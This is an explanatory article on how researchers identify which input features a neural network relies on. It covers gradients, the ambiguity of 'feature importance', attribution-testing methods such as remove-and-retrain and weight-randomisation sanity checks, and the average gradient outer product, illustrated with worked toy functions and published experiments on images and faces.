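# Using learned representations to identify the features a neural network selects, and how far they explain its outputs

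## What it means for a network to select features

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries in one row of a table, and produces an output, such as a price, a probability, or the next word of a text. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not specify which parts of the input the network should rely on. Through training, the network usually comes to depend heavily on some parts of its input and hardly at all on others, which researchers call feature selection.

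UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* (2024) describes a network that learns from labelled photographs to judge whether a person is wearing glasses. It comes to depend on the upper face and discards the hair and lower face. Someone who knows only the network's accuracy cannot tell whether it learned this or something else that happens to accompany glasses in those photographs. Finding out requires examining the weights, the values the network computes between input and output, or how the output changes with the input.

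### Layers, activations and gradients

A network computes its output in stages, or layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Together, a layer's activations are its representation of the input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

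Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. That direction comes from a gradient, which is a list of the rates at which one quantity changes as each of several others changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, whereas the study of feature selection mostly uses the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, after training has fixed the weights. Because the training examples specify only what the output should be, researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what its hidden layers compute.

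A function small enough to check by hand makes this concrete:

f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃

The function f has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The formula does not include x₄, so x₄ has no effect on the output. Across the sixteen possible inputs, the output takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. The gradient is (2, x₃, x₂, 0). A small increase in x₁ raises the output by twice that amount. A small increase in x₂ raises the output when x₃ is +1 and lowers it when x₃ is −1.

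A network with a single hidden layer of four units can compute this function:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂ − x₃), h₄ = ReLU(x₄)

output = 4h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 0·h₄ − 3

The sum h₂ + h₃ equals 2 when x₂ and x₃ agree and 0 when they differ, which is enough to recover their product. The unit h₄ depends on x₄, but its weight in the output is zero. The network matches the formula on all sixteen inputs but not at points between them, so the gradient above is the gradient of the formula, not of the network.

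### Two meanings of "feature"

In older machine learning, a feature is a component of the data, typically a column in a table. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts this with the word's use in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner computations, where a feature is something inside the model. Even there, the word has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in the space of activations, and components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out some task) among the things researchers have called features.

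The word "feature" causes further confusion because researchers apply it to two aspects of a representation, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call these aspects the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is the thing represented. Some researchers use "feature" for a vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction, and others use it for content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Both uses can appear in the same paper. For example, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, describe features as patterns in data and, a few pages later, apply the word to the activations that enter a layer.

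Distinguishing input features from internal features avoids most of this confusion. An input feature is a component of what the network receives, such as x₂. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property of the input. The example network has an internal feature for "x₂ and x₃ agree", but no single unit carries it, because h₂ responds when both are +1 and h₃ responds when both are −1. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes an internal feature by a feature vector, which gives its direction in activation space, and a feature activation, which measures how strongly the pattern is present for a given input. For agreement, the feature vector is (0, 1, 1, 0) and the feature activation is h₂ + h₃.

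Selection can also be static or dynamic. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, define static selection as happening once, during training, and permanently removing irrelevant features from the model, while dynamic selection happens separately for each input. For example, a word that doesn't affect the classification of one film review may decide that of another. The two kinds of selection are close in a linear model, because the gradient of the output with respect to a feature is that feature's weight for every input. They differ more when features interact. A complete static description of f is that it uses x₁, x₂ and x₃ and ignores x₄ over the whole dataset. An explanation of one prediction must add that raising x₂ increased the output because x₃ was +1, since raising x₂ could decrease the output for an input with a different x₃.

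### Five claims behind the word "important"

Someone who calls feature X important may mean that X is associated with the outcome, that X improves prediction, that the network encodes X, that changing X changes the network's output, or that X causes the outcome in the world. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) address this ambiguity by defining what makes a feature irrelevant, with a separate definition for each kind of relevance they consider.

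The outcome is the true answer the network is supposed to predict, while the output is the number it produces. Suppose the outcome in the example always equals f and the network above always predicts it correctly. We can then evaluate the first four claims as follows.

| Input | Correlation with the outcome | Rise in mean squared error without it | Best guess of its value from the hidden layer | Change in output when its sign flips |
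|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.89 | 4 | right 100% of the time | 4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | right 75% of the time | 2 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | right 75% of the time | 2 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | right 100% of the time | 0 |

No two columns agree on how to treat x₂ and x₄, except that x₂ beats x₄ in both the second and the fourth.

**Association.** The outcome depends on x₂ in all sixteen cases, but its correlation with x₂ is exactly zero. Half the cases have x₂ = +1 and half have x₂ = −1, and within each half the outcomes −3, −1, 1 and 3 occur equally often. The contribution of x₂ has the sign of x₃, so it cancels across the cases. No other statistic relating x₂ alone to the outcome would reveal the dependence, because the two are independent. Raskutti and colleagues use the example of the exclusive-or of two coin flips, which is the same function as x₂·x₃ with different labels. Neither coin alone gives any information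 about the result, but once one is known, the other determines it. Screening the columns of this dataset by correlation would discard x₂ and x₃ along with x₄.

The second claim, about prediction, compares the lowest achievable error with and without the feature. Without x₂, the best guess is 2x₁, which is always off by exactly 1. Removing x₃ as well does not increase the error further, so the increases from removing single features do not add up to the increase from removing them as a group. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring feature importance, makes a central distinction between methods that measure association and methods that measure this incremental value.

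The answer also depends on which models are compared. The best linear predictor is 2x₁ whether or not x₂ is available, so x₂ wrongly appears worthless. Considering only linear models can also make a redundant input appear necessary. Raskutti and colleagues describe a dataset with an input x, a second input equal to x², and an outcome also equal to x². The second input is fully determined by x, but a linear model can't fit the data without it.

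**Encoding.** A network encodes a feature if someone can recover it from the network's activations. The hidden layer above encodes x₄ perfectly, since h₄ is 1 when x₄ is +1 and 0 otherwise, although the output never uses it. The layer encodes x₂ only in part, even though the output depends on it. When x₂ and x₃ differ, h₂ and h₃ are both zero, and nothing in the layer shows which of the two features was positive.

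According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, research between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length, but drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care. Raskutti and colleagues do not include encoding among the kinds of relevance they define, and they mention learned representations only as a possible extension of their framework.

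**Effect on the output.** The fourth claim concerns only the function that the network computes. In the strictest version, a feature is irrelevant if changing it never alters the output while the other inputs stay fixed. A weaker version requires this only near one particular input, and the weakest requires only that the gradient with respect to the feature be zero at that point. Under all three versions, x₄ is irrelevant to f and x₂ is not. Averaging can still hide the effect of x₂. Partial dependence fixes x₂ at one value and averages f over all settings of the other inputs, and the average here is 0 for either value of x₂, which gives a flat line. Raskutti and colleagues give the same product of two inputs as a case where partial dependence fails.

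In the example, the second and fourth claims pick out the same features, partly because the inputs are independent. Real inputs overlap in the information they carry. If a model averages two identical columns, either column can be removed without any loss of accuracy, because the other holds the same information, but the model responds to a change in each. Raskutti and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to tell two tumour types apart from 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples, many of the measurements strongly correlated. Integrated gradients, a method that measures how the output responds to each input, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probabilities switched quickly as its level varied. Knockoffs, a statistical test for information that the other measurements lack, did not detect any such information in beta-catenin. Both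 results are valid because the methods measure different things.

**Cause.** The table provides no evidence for or against the fifth claim. In the example, x₁ is +1 exactly when the outcome is positive. x₁ may drive the outcome, or it may be a laboratory reading that records the outcome's sign after the fact. Both possibilities produce the same data and the same trained network. If x₁ is only a reading, altering it by hand changes the network's output by 4 but doesn't change the outcome. A variable can also be a cause and add nothing to prediction, if it affects the outcome only through a second variable that is in the dataset.

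Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, if experimenters assign a feature's value at random, the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if it is causally relevant. But their definition of causal relevance compares the distribution of outcomes across a population. If f were the causal law, switching x₂ from −1 to +1 would change the outcome by 2 in every case, up in half of them and down in the other half. The distribution would stay the same, so x₂ would not count as a cause under this definition. Yet their table of simulated datasets lists inputs of this kind as causally relevant. The table seems to follow the more natural reading, on which x₂ is a cause because changing it changes the outcome in individual cases.

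### The claim from 2024

In March 2024, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin published an article in *Science* on how networks come to select features. It centres on the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix built from the gradients of the output with respect to the inputs across a dataset. In UC San Diego's accompanying statement, Beaglehole said that with the formula, "one can simply interpret which features the network is using". Belkin said that without an understanding of how networks learn, it is "very hard to establish whether neural networks produce reliable, accurate, and appropriate responses". He was more cautious about the mechanism, saying that it explains at least some of how selective attention works in networks.

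Beaglehole's claim is of the fourth kind, that changing X changes the output. The team's earlier preprint strongly supports this reading. In it, Radhakrishnan and colleagues start from the idea of ranking features by how much perturbing them changes the prediction, which for very small perturbations is the size of the gradient. They do not claim that the features found this way cause the outcome being predicted. They include networks that rely on spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data without being a sound reason for it, and they count the ability to expose such cases as a strength of the method.

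Belkin's remark treats understanding as necessary for establishing that a network is reliable, but does not specify how much else is needed. It is not about the importance of any one feature.

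## Choosing a test of whether a feature matters

The five claims behind the word "important" need different evidence, so researchers have to decide which claim they are testing before they choose a test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from what statisticians call the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question.

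It also matters that researchers choose a test before seeing the results, because tests can disagree about the same method. Researchers often express a feature's importance as an attribution, a score for its share in one prediction. The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Two overlapping teams at Google Brain tested gradients on networks that classify photographs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) concluded that gradients passed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) found that gradients located informative pixels no better than random guessing. The teams ran different tests, so both results can be correct. But a researcher who tries several tests and reports only the favourable one can make almost any method look sound.

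Judging an attribution by whether it looks sensible is no substitute for testing it. Khakzar (2023) explains in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* that early attribution methods for images won acceptance because they highlighted the object a person would look at. That assumes the network relies on that object too. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct attribution highlights the water and looks wrong. Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps (attributions drawn as images).

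Researchers commonly use four tests. Two of them, replacing a feature and removing it before retraining, can test the feature directly or evaluate an attribution method by testing the features it ranks highest. The other two, planting a feature and randomising the weights, only evaluate attribution methods.

### Replacing the feature

To test directly whether changing a feature changes the network's output, the experimenter replaces the feature's value with a neutral one, leaves the weights unchanged, and compares the outputs.

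The example function f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃ outputs 3 at (1, 1, 1). Setting x₂, x₃, or both to 0 lowers the output by 1, because the product is 0 in each case. Adding the separate effects of x₂ and x₃ would give 2, twice their joint effect.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If x₅ and x₆ both equal 1, the function max(x₅, x₆) outputs 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. A test that removes one feature at a time would therefore score both at zero, even though the whole output comes from them. Khakzar gives the example of a network that can recognise a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers.

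Adding features to a blank input helps distinguish these cases. When x₅ = x₆ = 0, restoring either one brings the output back to 1. When x₂ = x₃ = 0, restoring either one has no effect, because the product stays at zero. So removal detects x₂ and x₃ but misses x₅ and x₆, and addition does the reverse. Testing every possible group would detect both pairs, but twenty features already form more than a million groups.

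Researchers usually remove features in order of attribution, highest first, and check whether the output falls faster than it does when they remove features in random order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the insertion curve, which starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and adds features in the same order. If the attribution is faithful, the output should rise quickly.

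These results all depend on the replacement value. Zero is not a fully neutral choice, because the inputs in the example are always +1 or −1, and the four-unit network can differ from f on other inputs. At (1, 0, 0), for example, it gives 1 instead of 2. The table shows how far the output falls from its value at (1, 1, 1).

| Replacement value | x₂ only | x₃ only | x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, in the formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |
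| 0, in the network | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, in either | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over +1 and −1, in either | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula and the network fit the data equally well but give different effects for setting both features to 0, because training never determined the network's output there. Replacing both with −1 seems harmless because their product is again 1. Averaging over values from the data avoids unfamiliar combinations here, but only because the inputs are independent. In a medical table, the same procedure could combine an adult's height with an infant's weight.

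The problem is severe with images. Black is a common replacement colour, but Khakzar points out that a black patch can introduce new features and cannot remove an object that is itself black. One alternative is to fill the gap with plausible content based on the surrounding pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that replacing a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the mean colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so lost information can explain at most about 13 points of the 76-point fall. The rest came from showing the network images unlike any in its training.

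Recent work still has this problem. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which compares explanations across different models that fit the data about equally well, lists unfamiliar inputs among its limitations and reports that its results are sensitive to the size of the changes. A large effect from replacing a feature's value shows that the network responds to that particular change. Concluding that the network relies on the feature for ordinary inputs requires a further inference, which is safer when several plausible replacement values give similar results.

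### Removing the feature and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing networks on unfamiliar inputs. They used an attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image, and replaced the top-scoring share with the mean colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does when pixels are removed at random.

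The test covered 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through ReLU units) reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Two variants did far better than random. Both compute the attribution for several noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squared scores and the other takes their variance.

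ROAR measures whether the remaining inputs are enough to predict the label, which is the second of the five claims. This may not reflect what the original network does. With the two identical columns in the previous section, removing one does not reduce accuracy, because a new network can learn to use the other even if the original network ignored it. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point about ROAR in general, saying that it is more an indicator of the dataset's key features because it scores a series of retrained models.

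Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. To catch redundant features, they remove increasing shares of the input and look for a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy of a feature is removed. If a model ignores some inputs by design, they advise blanking those inputs before retraining, since the new model could otherwise start using them and hide the drop in accuracy.

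Their check on artificial data shows how the two tests differ. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all twelve uninformative features were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

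But the way the data were generated supports a different reading. All 16 features also contain a shared random disturbance, so the twelve without signal still reveal how large it is. A linear model fitted to all 16 will generally use the twelve to subtract the disturbance from the other four. Blanking the twelve ruins the subtraction, so the replacement test correctly showed that the fitted model's accuracy depends on them. Retraining correctly showed that the data don't make them necessary, because a retrained model can do the subtraction with the four informative features alone.

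A ROAR score can mislead even as a measure of the data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop) compares two ways of removing half of each photograph in a dataset of bird species. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when random pixels were removed and 28% when one random rectangle was removed. Neither choice used any information about a network. The rectangle destroyed more of the bird, because removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show nearly the same thing.

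An attribution method can therefore score better by producing smooth maps, which lead the test to remove whole patches. Song and colleagues applied an ordinary blur to existing maps, without access to the network or the images, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blur also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant that other researchers designed to reduce such distortions. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better score does not prove that a map is more faithful. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to the score.

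### Planting a feature with a known role

For a real network, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. One solution is to build a dataset in which the experimenter decides what determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate networks to predict each one. For the same image, a good attribution method should highlight the shape for one network and the digit for the other.

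The weakness is that the experimenter controls the label but not how the network predicts it. Khakzar considers images in which a red rectangle determines the label. The network might use the whole rectangle, only its edges, or just one part of it. An attribution that highlights only the edges would seem to miss most of the feature, but it would be correct if the network used only the edges.

The replacement test can narrow this down. If covering the inside of the rectangle leaves the output unchanged, the network probably isn't using the inside. Khakzar's own solution starts from the trained network and uses optimisation to generate features with a chosen effect on its output. The experimenter then knows the feature's role in the network as well as in the dataset.

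Failing a test with a planted feature is often more informative than passing it. A method that highlights every object regardless of the label is hard to defend, and so is one that gives x₄ credit for the output of f. A method that passes has only been shown to work on features like the planted one, which tends to be a single object with clear boundaries. Finding a red rectangle is little evidence that a method can handle a redundant pair like x₅ and x₆. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* tests whether explanations and models change consistently with each other, so it needs no planted feature and works on any real dataset. However, explanations can be consistent without being correct.

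### Repeating the analysis with random weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an attribution that looks the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers cannot be showing what the network learned. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights, both cumulatively from the output layer down and one layer at a time, and compared the attribution maps from before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

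Gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that scores image regions using gradients at a late layer, both changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails in this way is useless for debugging a network, because its maps would not reflect the fault.

Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. If a method passes, it will still pass when its ranking is reversed so that the least important feature comes first, because the maps from the trained and the random network differ exactly as much as before.

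The result also depends on how the experimenter measures similarity. When Adebayo and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but dropped to zero almost immediately when they included the signs. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of a medical image classifier, reports a similar conflict between measures. After randomisation, one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change, but the overlap between the top-scoring tenths of the two maps was 0.109, about what chance would give.

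Testers must also choose which weights to randomise. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions of the test that randomise the whole network, a single layer, or successive layers from either end. These versions can give opposite results. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the correlation with the original map was 0.92 when only the fourth layer was randomised and 0.02 when every layer from the top down to the fourth was randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between maps from a method called SplitLRP before and after randomising the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier. The maps clearly fail to show what those layers do, though they might still describe the earlier layers, which kept their trained weights.

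The result of the test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* repeated the test on its constructed images, and both Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure was therefore partly due to the images and the task.

Better controls make the comparison easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of explanations for weather-type models, randomised the weights with five seeds. It compared the trained model's explanations with the random models' explanations, the random models' explanations with one another, and both kinds with the input. Comparing the random models' explanations with one another gives a baseline for how similar two uninformative explanations are, which a single correlation does not provide. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's explanation resembled the random ones less than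 the random ones resembled each other.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting evidence about networks into three levels. Associational evidence shows which things occur together in observed data. Interventional evidence shows what happens, usually on average, when an experimenter changes something. Counterfactual evidence concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

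Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that layer contains information about refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. A counterfactual question asks what change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it answered.

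The paper counts replacing an input as an intervention, but elsewhere it classes attribution methods, including gradients, as associational because they don't intervene on the process that generates the data. That seems too strict for claims about the network alone, since the gradient gives the exact effect of a very small replacement. It is right for claims about the world, because editing a patient's record doesn't change the patient.

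Counterfactual claims also require deciding what stays fixed. For f at (1, 1, 1), changing only x₂ to −1 lowers the output from 3 to 1. But if x₃ always copies x₂ in the world, a real case with x₂ = −1 would also have x₃ = −1, and the output would still be 3. The network can be run on either input, but it contains no information about which one would really have occurred.

An intervention can also show that a feature is enough to shift the output without showing that it is necessary. In max(x₅, x₆), turning on x₅ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but when both are on, turning off x₅ leaves the output at 1. Joshi and colleagues warn against calling a component "the" mechanism on this kind of evidence.

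In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This estimate is rough because a language model made the main annotations under human oversight, seven language models agreed only moderately when they repeated the classification, and the share ranges from 47% to 54% depending on how one treats conventional phrases.

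The table matches each question to a test. The first five rows follow the five claims about a feature, the sixth is about a single prediction, and the last two are about attribution methods.

| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature go with the outcome? | Measure the association in the data | Whether the network uses the feature |
| Does the feature improve prediction? | Remove it from all the data and retrain | Whether the original network relied on it |
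| Does the network encode the feature? | Try to recover it from the activations | Whether the output depends on it |
| Does changing the feature change the output? | Replace it, alone and in groups, with several plausible values | Whether the effect holds for other inputs |
| Does the feature cause the outcome in the world? | Assign its value at random in a real experiment | Whether the network uses the feature |
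| Would this prediction have been different? | Replace the feature in this input and hold the rest fixed | Whether the rest would really have stayed the same |
| Can an attribution method find a feature that matters? | Plant one and confirm that the network uses it | Whether the method finds less obvious features |
| Does an attribution method reflect what the network learned? | Repeat the analysis with random weights | Whether the attribution is correct |

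## Measuring which inputs move the output across a dataset

A gradient describes a network's behaviour only around one input. Describing what the network relies on across a dataset requires combining the gradients from many inputs. Averaging them fails on the example function f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₃, which averages to zero, so x₂ looks as irrelevant as x₄, which does not appear in f. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) prevents this cancellation by multiplying slopes together before averaging.

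If a network has d input features, its gradient at an example x is a column of d slopes, written ∇f(x). The outer product of this column with itself is a square table in which the entry in row j and column k is the j-th slope times the k-th slope. The AGOP is the average of these tables over the n examples in a dataset:

M = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each entry on the diagonal is an average of squared slopes, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel. The idea predates its use on neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues relate it to the expected gradient outer product, which appears in statistical work going back to 1989. Statisticians used gradient estimates to find the few variables that matter in a regression.

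### Computing the matrix

The first choice is which output to measure, because the formula above requires a single number, such as a predicted price or a classifier's score for "truck". For a network with several outputs, Radhakrishnan and colleagues sum the outer products for all the outputs. The sum shows which inputs move any of the scores, so finding what moves the "truck" score requires using that score alone.

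The second choice is the dataset. The matrix describes the network's behaviour around the examples used to compute it, so different examples can give a different matrix. The third is the layer. One can study input features by taking gradients with respect to the network's input, or study a later layer by treating the activations entering it as the input and the rest of the network as the function. For a later layer, the matrix's rows and columns stand for activations instead of pixels or table columns.

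For each example, the program runs backwards through the network once to compute the slopes, using the same algorithm that computes gradients in training. It adds the outer product of the slopes to a running total, then divides the total by n after the last example. The full AGOP can be difficult to store. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels contains 27,648 numbers, so its AGOP has about 764 million entries. The diagonal has only 27,648 entries, which the program can compute by squaring each slope and averaging over the examples.

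The gradient of f is (2, x₃, x₂, 0). The squared slopes are 4, 1, 1 and 0 in all sixteen cases, so the diagonal is (4, 1, 1, 0). The off-diagonal products 2x₃, 2x₂ and x₂·x₃ are each positive as often as negative, so they average to zero, and the products involving x₄'s slope are always zero. The square roots of the diagonal entries are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Each is half the size of the change in f when that input flips sign, because a flip moves the input by two units.

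The table compares f with the sum g = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and with the four-unit network that matches f on all sixteen inputs.

| Function | Diagonal | Entries off the diagonal | Direction with the largest average squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃ | 4, 1, 1, 0 | all zero | x₁ alone |
| g = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 2 for x₁ with x₂, 2 for x₁ with x₃, 1 for x₂ with x₃ | x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the proportions 2 : 1 : 1 |
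| Four-unit network | 8, ½, ½, 0 | ½ for x₂ with x₃ | x₁ alone |

The diagonals of f and g are identical, although the functions use x₂ and x₃ differently. The output of g depends on the three inputs only through one fixed combination, so raising x₂ and lowering x₃ by the same amount does not change it, whereas the same change usually does affect the output of f.

The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the matrix show this difference. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and each one's eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the output along it. The leading eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are 6, 0, 0 and 0 for g and 4, 1, 1 and 0 for f, so g responds to one direction and f responds to three.

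Even the full matrix does not show that f multiplies x₂ by x₃, because the function x₂² + x₃² also has zeros off the diagonal if the inputs are spread evenly around zero. Detecting the multiplication takes second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one input changes as another input changes. For f, the second derivative with respect to x₂ and x₃ is 1 everywhere. The AGOP uses only first derivatives, though Radhakrishnan and colleagues mention a related statistical method that averages second derivatives.

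The last row of the table shows that the AGOP describes the fitted function, not only its values on the data. The network's slope for x₁ is 4 when x₁ is +1 and 0 when x₁ is −1, so the average of its square is 8. When x₂ and x₃ differ, the units h₂ and h₃ are exactly at the corner of the ReLU function, where software conventionally sets the slope to zero, and this halves the entries for x₂ and x₃. The ratio between the entries for x₁ and x₂ is therefore 16 to 1 in the network and 4 to 1 in the formula, even though the two give the same output on every example in the dataset.

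Some versions of the method centre the gradients, which means subtracting the average gradient from each one before forming the products, and this can change the result completely. Radhakrishnan and colleagues centred the gradients in some of their experiments. The average gradient of f is (2, 0, 0, 0), so centring leaves a diagonal of (0, 1, 1, 0). The entry for the most influential input becomes zero because that input's slope is the same everywhere. It is therefore hard to interpret a published AGOP without knowing whether the gradients were centred.

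### Experiments with a known answer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on several problems where they had chosen what determined the outcome. One closely resembles the second term of f. Each example had 30 inputs, and the outcome was the product of the first two, each randomly +1 or −1.

They trained a network with a single hidden layer and a recursive feature machine (RFM) on 1,000 examples. An RFM is a non-neural model that alternates between fitting a predictor and reweighting its inputs by the predictor's AGOP. The RFM's AGOP and a corresponding matrix computed from the network's first-layer weights both singled out the two relevant inputs.

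In a second problem, the outcome depended on one fixed mixture of ten inputs. The AGOP's diagonal is of little help here, but its leading eigenvector should point along the mixture. The RFM recovered the correct matrix. The ordinary network did not, even though it explained 97% of the variance in its training data, and it recovered the matrix only after changes to its training. The error came from the network rather than the AGOP, which describes what a model has learned, whether or not that is correct.

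The image experiments used fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Several of the published pictures show the diagonal of the matrix computed from the first-layer weights, not the AGOP itself. The two look almost the same in these experiments, with correlations between 0.970 and 0.998 on four face-photograph tasks.

In one image experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew a star in the upper left corner of each of 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star fits in a patch of 7 by 8 pixels, 0.6% of the image. After training, the diagonal was concentrated on the star, and they concluded that the network relied solely on it.

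A variant of the experiment tracked the network during training. The dataset contained 500 planes and only 53 trucks, again with a star that revealed the class. The network soon classified nearly all its training images correctly, but its accuracy on test images stayed near 80%. With further training, the star pixels gained weight and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The star also revealed the class in the test images, so someone looking only at accuracy could have concluded that the network had become better at recognising trucks.

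Another dataset contained 50,000 images, each joining a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, to a handwritten digit from MNIST. The digit indicated the object's class, so either the photograph or the digit was enough, in principle, to predict the label. The diagonal was concentrated on the digit's pixels. This fits simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label even when others predict it equally well.

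The evidence is weaker here than in the problems with 30 or ten inputs. The correlation between the AGOP and the weight matrix was lower, at 0.85. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also infer from the matrices that altering the digit would change the prediction most, but they do not report swapping the digits while keeping the photographs and measuring the effect. This would have been a simple test, since the digit and the photograph each occupy a fixed half of the image.

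### Experiments on faces

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in images from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. They kept the first layer of one network at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network made fewer errors on new images. The diagonal of its first-layer weight matrix developed a pattern shaped like glasses.

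The comparison is good evidence that training the first layer helped, but only indirect evidence that the glasses-shaped region drove the predictions, because the experiment did not alter that region in the test images.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the selected pixels contain enough information for the task. They trained networks on several CelebA tasks and ranked the pixel values by the diagonal of the first-layer weight matrix. They kept the top 2% (553 of the 27,648 values in an image) and blanked the rest. They then trained new networks with the same design, starting from random weights, on the masked images. In many of the tasks, these networks were consistently more accurate than networks trained on whole images.

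This reverses the remove-and-retrain test by keeping the top-ranked inputs instead of removing them. As with that test, the results apply to the new network rather than the original. Part of the gain could come from giving the new network fewer irrelevant inputs to overfit. Comparing the selected pixels with 553 chosen at random, or with a compact patch in the middle of the face, would show how much the ranking itself contributed.

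A network trained on 40,000 CelebA images to judge whether a person is wearing lipstick was right on 90.79% of the test images. The diagonals of the AGOP and the weight matrix were brightest around the eyes, not the lips. To test whether the network relied more on the eyes than the lips, Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips and measured the accuracy, then did the same with the eyes. They repeated the experiment with an RFM.

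| Test images | Network's accuracy | Network's fall, in points | RFM's fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.79% | | |
| Lips replaced | 87.13% | 3.66 | 6.02 |
| Eyes replaced | 63.57% | 27.22 | 39.06 |

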